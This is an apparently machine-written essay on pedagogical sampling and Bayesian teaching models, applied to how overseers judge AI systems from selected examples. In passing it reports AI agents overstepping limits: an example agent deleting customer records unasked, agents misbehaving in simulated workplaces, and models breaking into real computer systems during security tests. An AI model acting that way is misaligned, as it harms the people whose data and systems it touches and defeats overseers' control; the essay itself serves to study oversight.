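# What research on teaching by example implies for AI systems that explain themselves to people

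## What changes when someone chooses the examples you learn from?

Teaching by example means showing particular cases to convey something general. For example, a parent points at a few dogs and the child learns the word. Learners learn more from examples when they believe a helpful teacher chose them, because they can also ask why the teacher chose those examples and not others. Cognitive scientists call this kind of selection pedagogical sampling and have modelled and tested it since 2008. Researchers in robotics and AI have adopted similar models, partly to build machines that can show people what to expect of them.

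When someone has to judge an AI system from only a few cases, it matters a good deal how those cases were chosen. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, did a hundred jobs for a company last week. The company's overseer (the person who must judge the system, correct it or decide whether to rely on it) has the log of a single job, in which the agent deleted customer records that nobody had asked it to delete. Before reading the log, she thought it equally likely that one of the hundred jobs had gone wrong like this or that ten had.

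If she pulled the log at random, it is strong evidence that ten logs contain a deletion rather than one, and her belief in ten should rise from 50% to 91%. If a colleague read all hundred logs looking for a deletion, he would have found one either way, so she has learned nothing about whether there was one or ten. If the colleague knows the logs well and picked this one to teach her how the agent goes wrong, she can conclude that deleting records is the agent's typical failure, since he would have shown her a more common one if he knew of it. She draws different conclusions from the same log because the selection rule differs, meaning how someone picked the examples shown from those he could have shown.

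### Where the selection rule enters the arithmetic

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data, here the example or examples that the learner has seen:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ [P(d | h′) × P(h′)]

The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gave the hypothesis before seeing any data. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of these data if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability she should give the hypothesis after seeing the data. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ she is considering, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

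The overseer's prior is 1/2 for each hypothesis. If the log was drawn at random, the likelihoods are 10/100 and 1/100, so her posterior for ten bad jobs is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. If her colleague went looking for a deletion, both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior stays at 0.5. P(d | h) is the probability that she is shown this log if h is true, which depends on both the agent and whoever picked the log. It is easy to misread it as the probability that the agent deletes records.

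The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Monty Hall problem. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, works through several versions of it. A car is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks Door 1, and Door 3 then opens to reveal no car. In the original game, the host knows where the car is and always opens an unchosen door without it, picking at random if he has two to choose from. He would open Door 3 half the time if the car were behind Door 1 and every time if it were behind Door 2, so switching to Door 2 wins with probability 2/3. If the host instead slips on a banana peel and knocks Door 3 open by accident, it is equally likely to be empty whether the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2, so switching wins only half the time. Rosenthal also imagines a tired host who always opens the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to, so if he opens Door 3, the car is certainly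 behind Door 2.

True statements can mislead in the same way. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how she chose which flips to report. If she settled on those three in advance, it is 8/9. If she reports every head, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17. The essay also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome evidence because someone selected it. In the overseer's case, her agent did delete those records, regardless of how the log reached her.

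Published accounts of AI failures mostly come from people who were looking for failures, and the better ones disclose this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents misbehaving in simulated workplaces. The researchers open each case study with the clearest transcript they found, and they caution that they aimed their search at interesting failures. To measure frequencies, they ran each scenario separately, 20 times per model. They note that a low rate for a model may still only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

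After its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found four incidents, one of which an earlier, smaller search had missed. Someone who took a transcript from one of these incidents for an ordinary day's work would be badly wrong. Dividing the number of such transcripts by 481 million would not give a useful rate either, because the transcripts come largely from tests and training runs, where the mix of tasks is very different from ordinary use. The natural remedy would be a random sample of everyday behaviour, but Anthropic says that building evaluations that are representative of how a system behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

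An anecdote, as the term is used here, is an example whose selection rule nobody has stated. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming, which studies whether AI systems covertly pursue aims of their own. The paper compares this research with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and argues that researchers should rely less on anecdotes and add proper control conditions.

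### Three ways to point at a cat

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out three selection rules that a learner might assume. We can compare them using one word. Someone learning English hears the word "cat" for the first time, in a room with a tabby cat, a white cat, two dogs and six pieces of furniture. She thinks the word is equally likely to mean tabby, cat or pet. A speaker then points at the white cat and calls it a cat.

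Under weak sampling, the speaker picks something at random from everything in the room and then labels it correctly. He had a 1 in 10 chance of picking the white cat whatever the word means, so only the label gives information about the meaning. The label rules out "tabby" but does not help decide between "cat" and "pet". A speaker like this would usually have picked a piece of furniture and said that it is not a cat, which helps even less.

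In strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the true instances of the concept. If the word means "cat", there are two instances, so the speaker had a 1 in 2 chance of picking the white cat. If it means "pet", there are four, so the chance was 1 in 4. The learner should therefore favour "cat" by two to one. In general, the probability of picking each instance is one divided by the number of instances, so strong sampling leads a learner to favour smaller concepts.

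In pedagogical sampling an informed teacher chooses the examples to raise the learner's belief in the truth. Both cats are equally cats, but they are not equally useful for teaching the word, because the tabby would leave "tabby" open as a meaning. In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher's chance of showing an example grows with the belief in the true concept that the example would produce. In its simplest form:

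P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Take a learner who assumes strong sampling. The tabby would leave her with a belief of 2/7 in "cat", and the white cat with 2/3. A teacher who favours examples in that proportion shows the white cat 70% of the time. If the word meant pet, the same teacher would mostly point at a dog, which settles the matter, and would show the white cat only 13% of the time. A learner who knows that the speaker is choosing like this can put those two figures into Bayes' rule as likelihoods.

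| How the speaker picked | Chance of the white cat if the word means "cat" | Chance if it means "pet" | Learner's belief in "cat" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Strong sampling | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Pedagogical sampling | 70% | 13% | 84% |

The last row includes only one step of the reasoning. The teacher and learner can each also account for what the other expects, and a full model solves for both at once, which raises the figure further.

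A literal reader interprets examples as if nobody had chosen them to inform. She ends up at 50% if she assumes weak sampling and 67% if she assumes strong sampling. A pedagogical reader assumes a helpful teacher chose the examples and ends up at 84%. Much of the difference comes from the dogs. Pointing at either dog would have made "pet" obvious, so the pedagogical reader learns something from the teacher pointing at neither. But her 84% is too confident if the speaker was pointing at random, while the literal reader is too cautious if a teacher did choose the examples.

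The right reading depends on what the speaker knows and wants, and a learner often has to guess at both. Shafto, Goodman and Frank illustrate this in *Learning from others* with a search for good coffee in Paris. An obvious tourist buys a cup at one café. Véronique, a neighbour, buys one at another. A second neighbour, Madeleine, buys hers at a third café, catches your eye and nods at the coffee. All three bought coffee, but the tourist probably chose at random and Véronique may just have been short of time, while Madeleine meant to tell you something. In the formal model, the likelihood includes the probability of the action given the person's goal and the truth about the coffee. This term captures the learner's beliefs about the person's knowledge and aims. Madeleine could still have terrible taste in coffee, so a pedagogical reading is only as reliable as the teacher's knowledge and goodwill.

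### When the subject of the lesson is the machine

An AI system doing its work is in Véronique's position, because people can watch it and infer what they can. Its position is closer to Madeleine's when the system, or a program attached to it, selects what people see or hear so that they form correct expectations of its goals, abilities and failures. This selection is what it means for an AI to teach people about itself, and it takes three main forms.

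An AI system can explain itself by showing people examples of its behaviour. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wanted passengers to be able to predict how a self-driving car would weigh safety against efficiency. On an empty motorway every such car keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit, so a passenger learns nothing about how this one makes the trade-off. She learns much more from watching it speed up and cut in ahead of another car. Their program therefore searches for traffic situations in which the car's normal driving would most increase the probability an observer assigns to the car's true priorities. The program chooses only the situations and does not exaggerate the car's behaviour.

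An AI can also teach by showing people example cases with the verdicts they illustrate. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given a photograph. One photograph showed a barn, which the classifier had called a flagpole. To help people predict the label, the researchers showed them two labelled barns and two labelled flagpoles from the classifier's training images. They had chosen these images so that a computer model of a human learner would reach the same wrong verdict as the classifier.

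The remaining form is explanation in words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes extended conversations in which a language model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to help her understand the model. The paper compares the model to a teacher who expects to be judged by how much the student understands.

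An AI tutor that teaches mathematics also picks examples with a learner in mind, and the same formulas describe how it chooses them. But the tutor's lesson is wrong if the mathematics is false, whereas a lesson about the AI itself is wrong if the system then behaves differently. A careful pupil can check a proof without knowing anything about the tutor. In the barn task, however, someone who answers "barn" is right about the photograph but wrong about the AI. A borderline case is the chess system that Kim and colleagues imagine, which would teach strong players concepts that no human has yet formed. Its lessons would be about both chess and how the system represents the game.

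People also teach machines what they want, and much work in robotics studies this. It is easy to confuse with machines teaching people because the mathematics is so similar. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to her destination and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who only wants to get there is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass. When the robot sees her keep to the pavement, it concludes that grass is forbidden if it assumes she is teaching. If it assumes she is just walking, and it started out undecided, it should put the odds that grass is forbidden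 at only two to one.

In that work, the machine learns from a person's behaviour, and its designers can decide whether it interprets that behaviour literally or as teaching. Huang and colleagues describe their problem as the same one with human and robot swapped. The passenger has to infer the car's priorities from how it drives, and designers can't decide how she interprets what she sees. She may take it literally or as teaching, but either way she will interpret it less exactly than a machine would, because people often cannot tell a perfect manoeuvre from one that is very slightly off.

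## How does a learner reason about why a teacher chose an example?

A teacher who picks an example has to guess what the learner will conclude from it, and the learner's conclusion depends on why she thinks the teacher picked it. Shafto and colleagues model this mutual dependence with one equation for the teacher and one for the learner, and then look for behaviour that satisfies both.

### One equation for the teacher and one for the learner

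P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

These are the two steps from the cat example, where α was 1. The teacher favours examples that would strengthen the learner's belief in the truth, and the learner uses the teacher's probability of showing each one as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0, he picks at random, with equal probability, from all the examples that fit the truth. If one example would leave the learner twice as confident in the truth as another would, the teacher is twice as likely to show it at α = 1 and four times as likely at α = 2. As α grows without limit, he shows only the best example.

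To always show the best example, a teacher must know exactly which hypotheses the learner is considering, how likely she finds each one and how she reads examples. Shafto and colleagues prefer a teacher who favours good examples but doesn't always choose the best one, because his choices still work if he is somewhat wrong about her. They set α, which controls how strongly the teacher favours better examples, to 1 for all their results.

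Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a guess about how the teacher behaves and work out what a learner who expected that would believe. The next step is to work out what a teacher who expected that learner would show, then what a learner who expected that teacher would believe, and so on. Each step of reasoning about the other's expectations adds one to the recursion level. Eventually another round changes nothing, and the numbers then satisfy both equations. Mathematicians call this solution a fixed point and the method fixed-point iteration.

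### A worked example with one moderate failure

An overseer wants to know how bad an AI agent's failures get. A minor failure might be a typo in a report, a moderate one sending the report to the wrong team, and a severe one deleting customer records. She considers three possibilities and finds them equally likely:

- A: the agent's failures are all minor.
- B: they are minor or moderate.
- C: they are minor, moderate or severe.

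A colleague then shows her one moderate failure. This rules out A, so she has to decide between B and C. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore how often each kind of failure happens.

Suppose first that the colleague used weak sampling. He picked one of the three kinds at random, searched the agent's records for it and reported whether he found it. The table gives the chance that he picks each kind and finds it.

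| Kind of failure found | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Moderate | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Severe | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The overseer reads along the "moderate" row and finds the same chance under B and C, so she should give C a probability of 0.50.

Under strong sampling, the colleague picks at random from the kinds of failure that the agent does make.

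| Kind of failure shown | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Moderate | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| Severe | 0% | 0% | 33% |

A moderate failure is now more likely under B than under C, by 50 to 33, so the probability of C drops to 0.40. Repeating this calculation for the other rows gives the beliefs of an overseer who assumes strong sampling and reads the example literally.

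| After seeing | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor failure | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| A moderate failure | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| A severe failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Now suppose that the colleague knows the agent well and wants to teach her, with α = 1. If C is true, he looks down the last column. A minor failure would leave her 18% confident in C, a moderate one 40% and a severe one 100%. He chooses each failure with probability proportional to these figures, so he shows the severe one 100/158, or 63%, of the time. If B is true, he compares 27% for a minor failure with 60% for a moderate one, and mostly shows the moderate one.

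| Kind of failure shown | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100% | 31% | 11% |
| Moderate | 0% | 69% | 25% |
| Severe | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The last column adds up to 99% because of rounding. An overseer who expects this teacher uses the percentages in his table as her likelihoods. When she sees a moderate failure, she compares 69% with 25%, and her probability for C falls to about 0.27.

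| After seeing | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor failure | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| A moderate failure | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| A severe failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

That is one round of pedagogical reasoning. In the next, the colleague can expect her to interpret his choice this way, which makes him even less likely to show a moderate failure if he has a severe one. She can expect that too, so her belief in C keeps falling.

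| Rounds of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in C after a moderate failure | 40% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 1% |

It tends to 0 as the rounds continue. At the fixed point, the learner infers A from a minor failure, B from a moderate failure and C from a severe failure. This is because a severe failure would have been conclusive, so a helpful colleague would have shown her one if the agent made severe failures.

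The learner gains partly from the teacher's choice of examples and partly from knowing that the teacher chose them. When the examples are random and the overseer reads them literally, she gives the truth a probability of 50%, averaged over the three possibilities. If her colleague chooses examples to teach her but she still reads them literally, the average rises to 60%. If she also knows that he is choosing them, it rises to 66% after one round and approaches 100% with further rounds.

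All these figures depend on α. After a single round, the probability of C is 40% at α = 0, 14% at α = 2 and 1% at α = 5. When α is low, further rounds also eventually stop lowering the probability. At α = 1/2, it settles at about 32%, because a teacher with that α still fairly often shows a moderate failure when he has a severe one to show.

### Why the starting point matters

The equations can have more than one solution. Suppose an agent makes only arithmetic and date errors. Either 80% of its errors are arithmetic and 20% are dates, or the reverse, and its overseer considers these two possibilities equally likely. If she sees a random error and it is arithmetic, she should be 80% confident that arithmetic is the main problem. A teacher with α = 1 who expects her to reason this way shows an arithmetic error 80% of the time when arithmetic is the main problem. If she expects the teacher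 to do this, she is again 80% confident after seeing an arithmetic error. Her original estimate was therefore already a solution, and she gains no information from knowing that a teacher chose the example.

The equations also hold if both figures are 90%, 50% or 20%. At 50%, the examples carry no information. At 20%, the teacher mostly shows date errors to convey that arithmetic is the problem, and the learner interprets them that way. The two equations allow this backwards code because they only require the teacher's choices and the learner's interpretations to be consistent with each other.

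The starting distribution, the first guess about the teacher, determines which solution is reached. Shafto and colleagues usually start from random sampling, which is weak sampling if the teacher can also show what the concept excludes and strong sampling if he can't. This ties the examples to what they would show if nobody had chosen them. It also keeps the teacher truthful, since an example that starts with probability zero stays at zero in every round. However long the colleague and overseer reason about each other, the colleague will never show a moderate failure by an agent that makes only minor ones.

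Arbitrary codes are a practical problem when engineers train one neural network to teach another. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) explain in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* that a teacher network and a student network that learn together could use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog". The student would learn well, but a person looking at the examples wouldn't understand them. To avoid this, the researchers trained the student on random examples first and then trained the teacher to pick examples for that student, which corresponds to a single round of the model. The teacher learned strategies that make sense to people. To teach a concept like "red circle", it picked two pictures that had only redness and roundness in common, so the student could tell that size and border didn't matter. Further rounds of training did not make its examples easier to interpret.

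### When the rounds are certain to settle

Without a proof that the rounds settle, we can't rule out that they cycle forever. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, proved a first convergence result for a version of the model with α = 1, which they call cooperative inference. When all hypotheses and examples start out equally likely, each round rescales a table. The learner's step divides every row by its total, and the teacher's step divides every column by its total. Mathematicians know this procedure as Sinkhorn–Knopp iteration and had already studied when it converges.

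When a table has as many examples as hypotheses, convergence requires a way to pair each example with a different hypothesis that it fits. Communication ends up perfect exactly when there is only one such pairing. In the overseer's case, a severe failure fits only C, so a moderate failure must be paired with B and a minor one with A. This is why her belief in C must tend to 0. In the arithmetic case, both kinds of error fit both hypotheses, so there are two pairings and some doubt remains.

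The learner can approach certainty slowly. In the paper's two-hypothesis case, one example fits both hypotheses and another fits only the larger. When the learner sees the example that fits both, her remaining belief in the larger hypothesis is 1/(2k) at her k-th step, so she must double the number of steps to halve that belief.

Real problems rarely have equal numbers of examples and hypotheses. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) removed the requirement that the numbers be equal and proved that the calculation converges for any rectangular table in which every example fits some hypothesis and every hypothesis has some example. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to unequal priors. These proofs guarantee that the calculation has an answer, but they do not show that people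 reach it. Most of the evidence on how many rounds people go through comes from research on language.

### The same reasoning in conversation

Linguists use nearly the same equations in a family of models called the rational speech act framework, which explains how people understand more than a sentence literally states. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) illustrates it with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, and a listener thinks it equally likely that Alex ate none, one, two, three or four. Taken literally, "some" only rules out none, so she would give four cookies a probability of 25%. But a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would probably have said "all", which leaves no doubt. With α = 1, he would say "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. Taking this into account, the listener gives four cookies a probability of only about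 6%. She has inferred "not all" just as the overseer inferred "not severe".

The speaker in these models follows this rule:

P_speaker(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(m | u) − cost(u)])

Here u is what the speaker says, m is what he means, and P_literal is the belief of a listener who takes words literally. If every utterance takes the same effort, the rule reduces to the teacher's equation. The cost term lets a speaker prefer shorter or easier phrases, and it would also matter in the overseer's case. Suppose the colleague is four times less inclined to show a severe failure, perhaps because the logs contain customers' private data. After one round, a moderate failure then leaves C at 41% instead of 27%.

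Human teachers seem to prefer simple examples, although saving effort may not be the reason. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people taught short patterns by designing necklaces that contained them. Their necklaces were simpler than the pedagogical model predicted, and adding a penalty for complexity did not fully explain the difference. The pedagogical model still did better than one that favoured simple examples without considering the learner's beliefs.

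Shafto and colleagues also point out that teaching is about general truths and uses examples that carry meaning by themselves, whereas the models of language mostly concern particular facts and words whose meaning people must learn. The models of language also usually stop after one or two rounds of reasoning. Goodman and Frank explain in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that starting the reasoning from a literal listener avoids an infinite recursion.

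Most people seem to stop early. Goodman and Frank describe several experiments in which participants did no better than chance when a message only made sense after deeper reasoning. In a more complex task, about 15% of participants showed signs of reasoning more deeply. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, compared the model's predictions with people's answers in a game where they had to work out which object a speaker meant. The match improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The best match came after a single round, with α = 0.9.

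Some evidence favours the full solution. If "two of the apples are red" literally means "at least two", one round of reasoning leaves a good deal of doubt about the number, while the full solution gives exactly two. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that the second result fits experiments with people better. But people hear numbers all the time and may have learned that "two" usually means exactly two. For an overseer who meets an unfamiliar set of failures, 20% to 30% is probably a better forecast of their belief in C than 0.

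Even in theory, extra rounds of reasoning don't always help the listener understand the speaker. Zaslavsky and colleagues disproved the conjecture that they do. Each round improves a combination of how well the listener understands and how freely the speaker can choose his words. The balance between the two depends on α, and for a broad class of cases they proved that the effect on understanding changes direction at α = 1. In the arithmetic example, when α = 2, the overseer's confidence rises from 80% to 94% after one round and then tends to 100%. When α = 1/2, it falls to 67% and then gradually to 50%, at which point the example gives her no information.

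### Nobody has to think through the rounds

The rounds are a way of calculating the solution, and people may well reach it another way. Shafto and colleagues stress that their model describes the outcome of pedagogical reasoning, and that the mental process behind it may involve no explicit recursion. An overseer who has learned that colleagues usually lead with the worst thing they found can see a minor first example and immediately conclude "probably nothing severe", without thinking about what her colleague thinks she thinks.

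Experience of teaching may give learners a shortcut for working out why a teacher chose an example. Someone who has often chosen examples may remember which ones suit which lesson, and can draw on that memory as a learner. Shafto and colleagues suggest this to explain why participants who had first played the teacher later came closer to the model's predictions as learners. If they are right, an experienced overseer might interpret examples much as the full model predicts, while a newcomer with the same information might interpret them more literally.

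### What the learner takes for granted

The fall from 40% towards 0 comes entirely from what the overseer believes about her colleague. The model makes four assumptions about him and about what the two of them share:

- The teacher knows the truth. Suppose that the colleague always shows the worst failure he knows of, but if the agent does make severe failures, there is a one in four chance that he has never come across one. A moderate failure then leaves C at 20%, however carefully the overseer reasons.
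- The teacher wants the learner to believe the truth. A colleague who wanted to protect the agent's reputation might show the same moderate failure under B and C, and the probability of C would go back to 50%.
- The teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses, find them equally plausible beforehand and agree on which examples he could have shown. If company policy forbids him to share logs of severe failures and she doesn't know this, she will draw a conclusion from his silence that he never intended.
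- All of this is common knowledge, meaning that each of them knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A helpful expert whom the overseer takes for someone pulling logs at random will leave her at 40%.

No two people share exactly the same assumptions, but Wang, Wang and colleagues proved that slightly different assumptions lead to only slightly different solutions. A high α magnifies the differences. Their result covers small disagreements about the shared table and the priors, but it doesn't cover cases where an overseer trusts a teacher that has something to hide.

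## Do people choose and read examples the way the model predicts?

The model predicts that a teacher will pick examples that distinguish the truth from the alternatives, and that a learner who knows this will draw stronger conclusions than she would from a random sample. Shafto and colleagues tested both predictions in games where people taught or learned made-up concepts. Most teachers chose examples much as the model predicts. Learners also considered how the examples were chosen, but less reliably, and replications of a related experiment suggest that this effect is smaller than it first seemed.

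### Two points to teach a rectangle

In the rectangle game, a teacher sees a rectangle and clicks on points to help a learner work out where it is. A green circle appears if the point is inside the rectangle and a red cross if it is outside. The learner sees only these marks and draws the rectangle where she thinks it is. Every point inside the rectangle is an equally true example, but two points in opposite corners are far more useful than two in the middle. A learner who knew nothing about how the teacher picks points would need six to be certain: two in opposite corners and one just outside each side.

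Seventy-three students at the University of Louisville took part, 18 of them as teachers. After adjusting for area, the corners' share of the inside points was 0.87 and the rest of the rectangle's was 0.13. Random clicking would have given each 0.50. For the outside points, the share in the band nearest the boundary was 0.97, compared with a third for random clicking.

The 18 teachers then became learners, along with 26 students who had not taught. All 44 believed that a teacher had picked the points they saw, although a computer had generated them. When they saw two inside points, they drew rectangles with those points in the corners, and when they saw two outside points, they drew the boundary close to them. The remaining 29 students, who had no teacher choosing for them, did neither reliably.

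The groups differed as the model predicts, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing in a teacher. Those 29 students picked their own points, clicking twice on the board and then finding out whether each point was inside the rectangle. They therefore differed from the other learners in what they did and saw, as well as in what they believed about a teacher. A student who is still looking for the rectangle can't aim for its corners, so even a perfect reasoner would not assume that her own points had landed there. Shafto and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner who assumes strong sampling would draw a fairly tight rectangle around two inside points, though not as tight as a pedagogical reader would.

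The results were more mixed when learners saw one point inside and one outside. Students who had taught first tended to put the inside point in a corner, as the model predicts, but those who had only learned tended to keep it away from the corners, as the comparison group did.

### The same lines with a different story

A second experiment separated how someone chose the examples from what learners believed about the choice. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students in Berkeley 27 cards, each showing a "widget", a small box with a line in it. The lines ranged from 8 to 22 mm and clustered around an average of 14.5 mm. The students had to pick three cards to teach someone how long these lines tend to be. Nearly half picked one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one in between. Three cards drawn at random would give that mix only 18% of the time.

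Next, 84 other people each saw three cards. About half saw a set that one of the teachers had chosen, and the rest saw a random set. The researchers told some people in each half that a teacher had selected the cards and told the others that the cards were a random sample. Everyone then rated how likely nine new lines, from 1 to 28 mm, were to be widgets. The table ranks the four groups by how widely they generalized.

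| Who really picked the cards | Story: a teacher chose them | Story: they are a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Third widest | Widest |
| Nobody (random draw) | Narrowest | Second widest |

The two columns differ because people generalized more narrowly from the same kind of cards when they thought a teacher had picked them. The effect of the story was statistically significant (p < 0.005), as was the effect of the actual choice of cards (p < 0.05).

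Good examples lose much of their value when the learner thinks they are random. Suppose a teacher shows lines of 8, 14.5 and 22 mm to teach how long widgets are. A learner who knows the teacher chose them can take 8 and 22 as roughly the limits. But three random widgets would rarely include both the shortest and the longest, so a learner who thinks they are random should expect a much wider range. Because the teacher chose lines that mark the limits, her usual estimate of the standard deviation would be 7 mm, about twice the true 3.4 mm. By that estimate, almost any line between 1 and 29 mm could be a widget.

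Learners generalized most narrowly when they made the opposite mistake and thought a teacher had chosen random examples. If the cards show lines of 12, 14 and 17 mm, such a learner may take 12 and 17 as the limits and reject a genuine widget of 20 mm. Similarly, an overseer who mistakes a random log for a carefully chosen one could underestimate the range of an agent's behaviour.

Other researchers sometimes overstate this result. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, say that learners in the rectangle game did worse when told that helpful points were random. But the experiment that varied what learners were told used lines instead of rectangles. It measured how widely people generalized, so the loss of accuracy is an inference.

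### Working out what causes what

In a third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three variables with invented names, here called A, B and C, affect one another. Switching one on usually also switches on whatever it causes. A and B might both cause C, A might cause B which causes C, or A might cause both B and C. Teachers knew the arrangement and chose two variables to switch on as a demonstration for someone who didn't, and they could choose the same one twice. The model's predictions matched their choices very closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for the three arrangements, though each correlation rests on only six possible pairs of variables.

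The learners' side of this experiment improves on the rectangle game because all the learners judged ready-made scenarios. One group believed that someone trying to work out the arrangement had chosen the switches, and the others believed that a teacher had. In one scenario, the person switches on A twice, and B and C come on both times. A could be causing both B and C directly, or A could be causing B, which then causes C. A teacher teaching the chain would have switched on B next, to show that C follows. Since the person repeated A, learners who believe a teacher chose the switches should conclude that A causes both directly.

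Learners who believed there was a teacher did favour that answer, both in this scenario and in another ambiguous one. The comparison group also leaned towards it in one of the two, though less strongly. For learners who had not taught beforehand, the difference from the comparison group was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Two other scenarios included a surprising event, such as A switching on both B and C the first time but only one of them the second. In those scenarios, only the learners who had taught beforehand drew the conclusions the model predicts.

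Across the rectangle and causal experiments, students who had taught first showed all seven effects the researchers looked for in learners, while those who had not taught showed four.

### One Dalmatian or three

Much of the other evidence comes from word learning. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, showed 22 adults a photograph of a Dalmatian, called it by a made-up name such as "fep", and asked them to find the other feps among 24 objects. Averaged across this and similar trials with peppers and trucks, the adults extended the word to 76% of the broader matches, such as dogs of other breeds. When they saw three examples of the same kind, such as three Dalmatians, the figure dropped to 16%. For three- and four-year-olds, it dropped from 40% to 6%. In the children's version, the experimenter named the single object three times, so children heard the word equally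 often whether they saw one example or three.

Strong sampling explains the drop. If one dog in ten is a Dalmatian and "fep" means dog, one random fep has a 1 in 10 chance of being a Dalmatian, but three have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being Dalmatians. Psychologists call the drop the suspicious coincidence effect. It requires only that the speaker picks from true instances, so it doesn't show that learners expect the speaker to be helpful.

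Spencer, Perone and colleagues argue that ordinary memory could produce the same pattern. Researchers have long known that how widely people generalize depends on how varied the examples are and whether they appear together. According to *Learning words in space and time*, the effect vanishes or reverses when the examples appear one after another, and a model of the memory process reproduces both results. But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) tested 511 people online and found the effect whether the examples appeared together or in sequence. Even if timing turns out not to matter, people might narrow a word's meaning by noticing what three similar pictures have in common, without considering how anyone picked them.

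Xu and Tenenbaum addressed this in a separate study by keeping the examples the same and changing who chose them. In one group, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher pointed out one and the learner picked two more of that kind, both correct. Learners took the word more narrowly when the teacher had chosen all three. The effect was very large, but only 14 adults took part.

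Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times with 1,185 people in total. The result went in the predicted direction every time, but it was statistically reliable only in the two experiments whose pictures most closely resembled the originals. Pooling these results with the original studies gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 that Xu and Tenenbaum had found in adults. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a random person taught by a teacher would generalize more narrowly than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 85% under the original estimate.

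Even the smaller figure is somewhat uncertain. Lewis and Frank excluded about a third of their participants, partly because some people in the self-choosing group picked objects outside the narrow category. Nobody in the teacher group could be excluded for that reason, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An average effect of this size can also hide large differences between people. Lewis and Frank cite Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), who found that people vary a good deal in how strongly they assume that examples come from the concept itself. Some generalized as if they assumed strong sampling and others weak sampling, and the cover story about where the examples came from made no difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favoured smaller categories more often when the instructions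 made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently. If an AI system shows the same examples to a hundred overseers, they will therefore probably interpret them in several different ways, even if it tells all of them how it chose the examples.

### Infants and natural pedagogy

Even infants show some sensitivity to selection rules. In an experiment by Xu and Denison (2009), which Shafto and colleagues describe, infants watched someone draw balls from a box. They were surprised when a blindfolded person drew an unlikely set, but much less surprised when the person could see into the box and might have been choosing.

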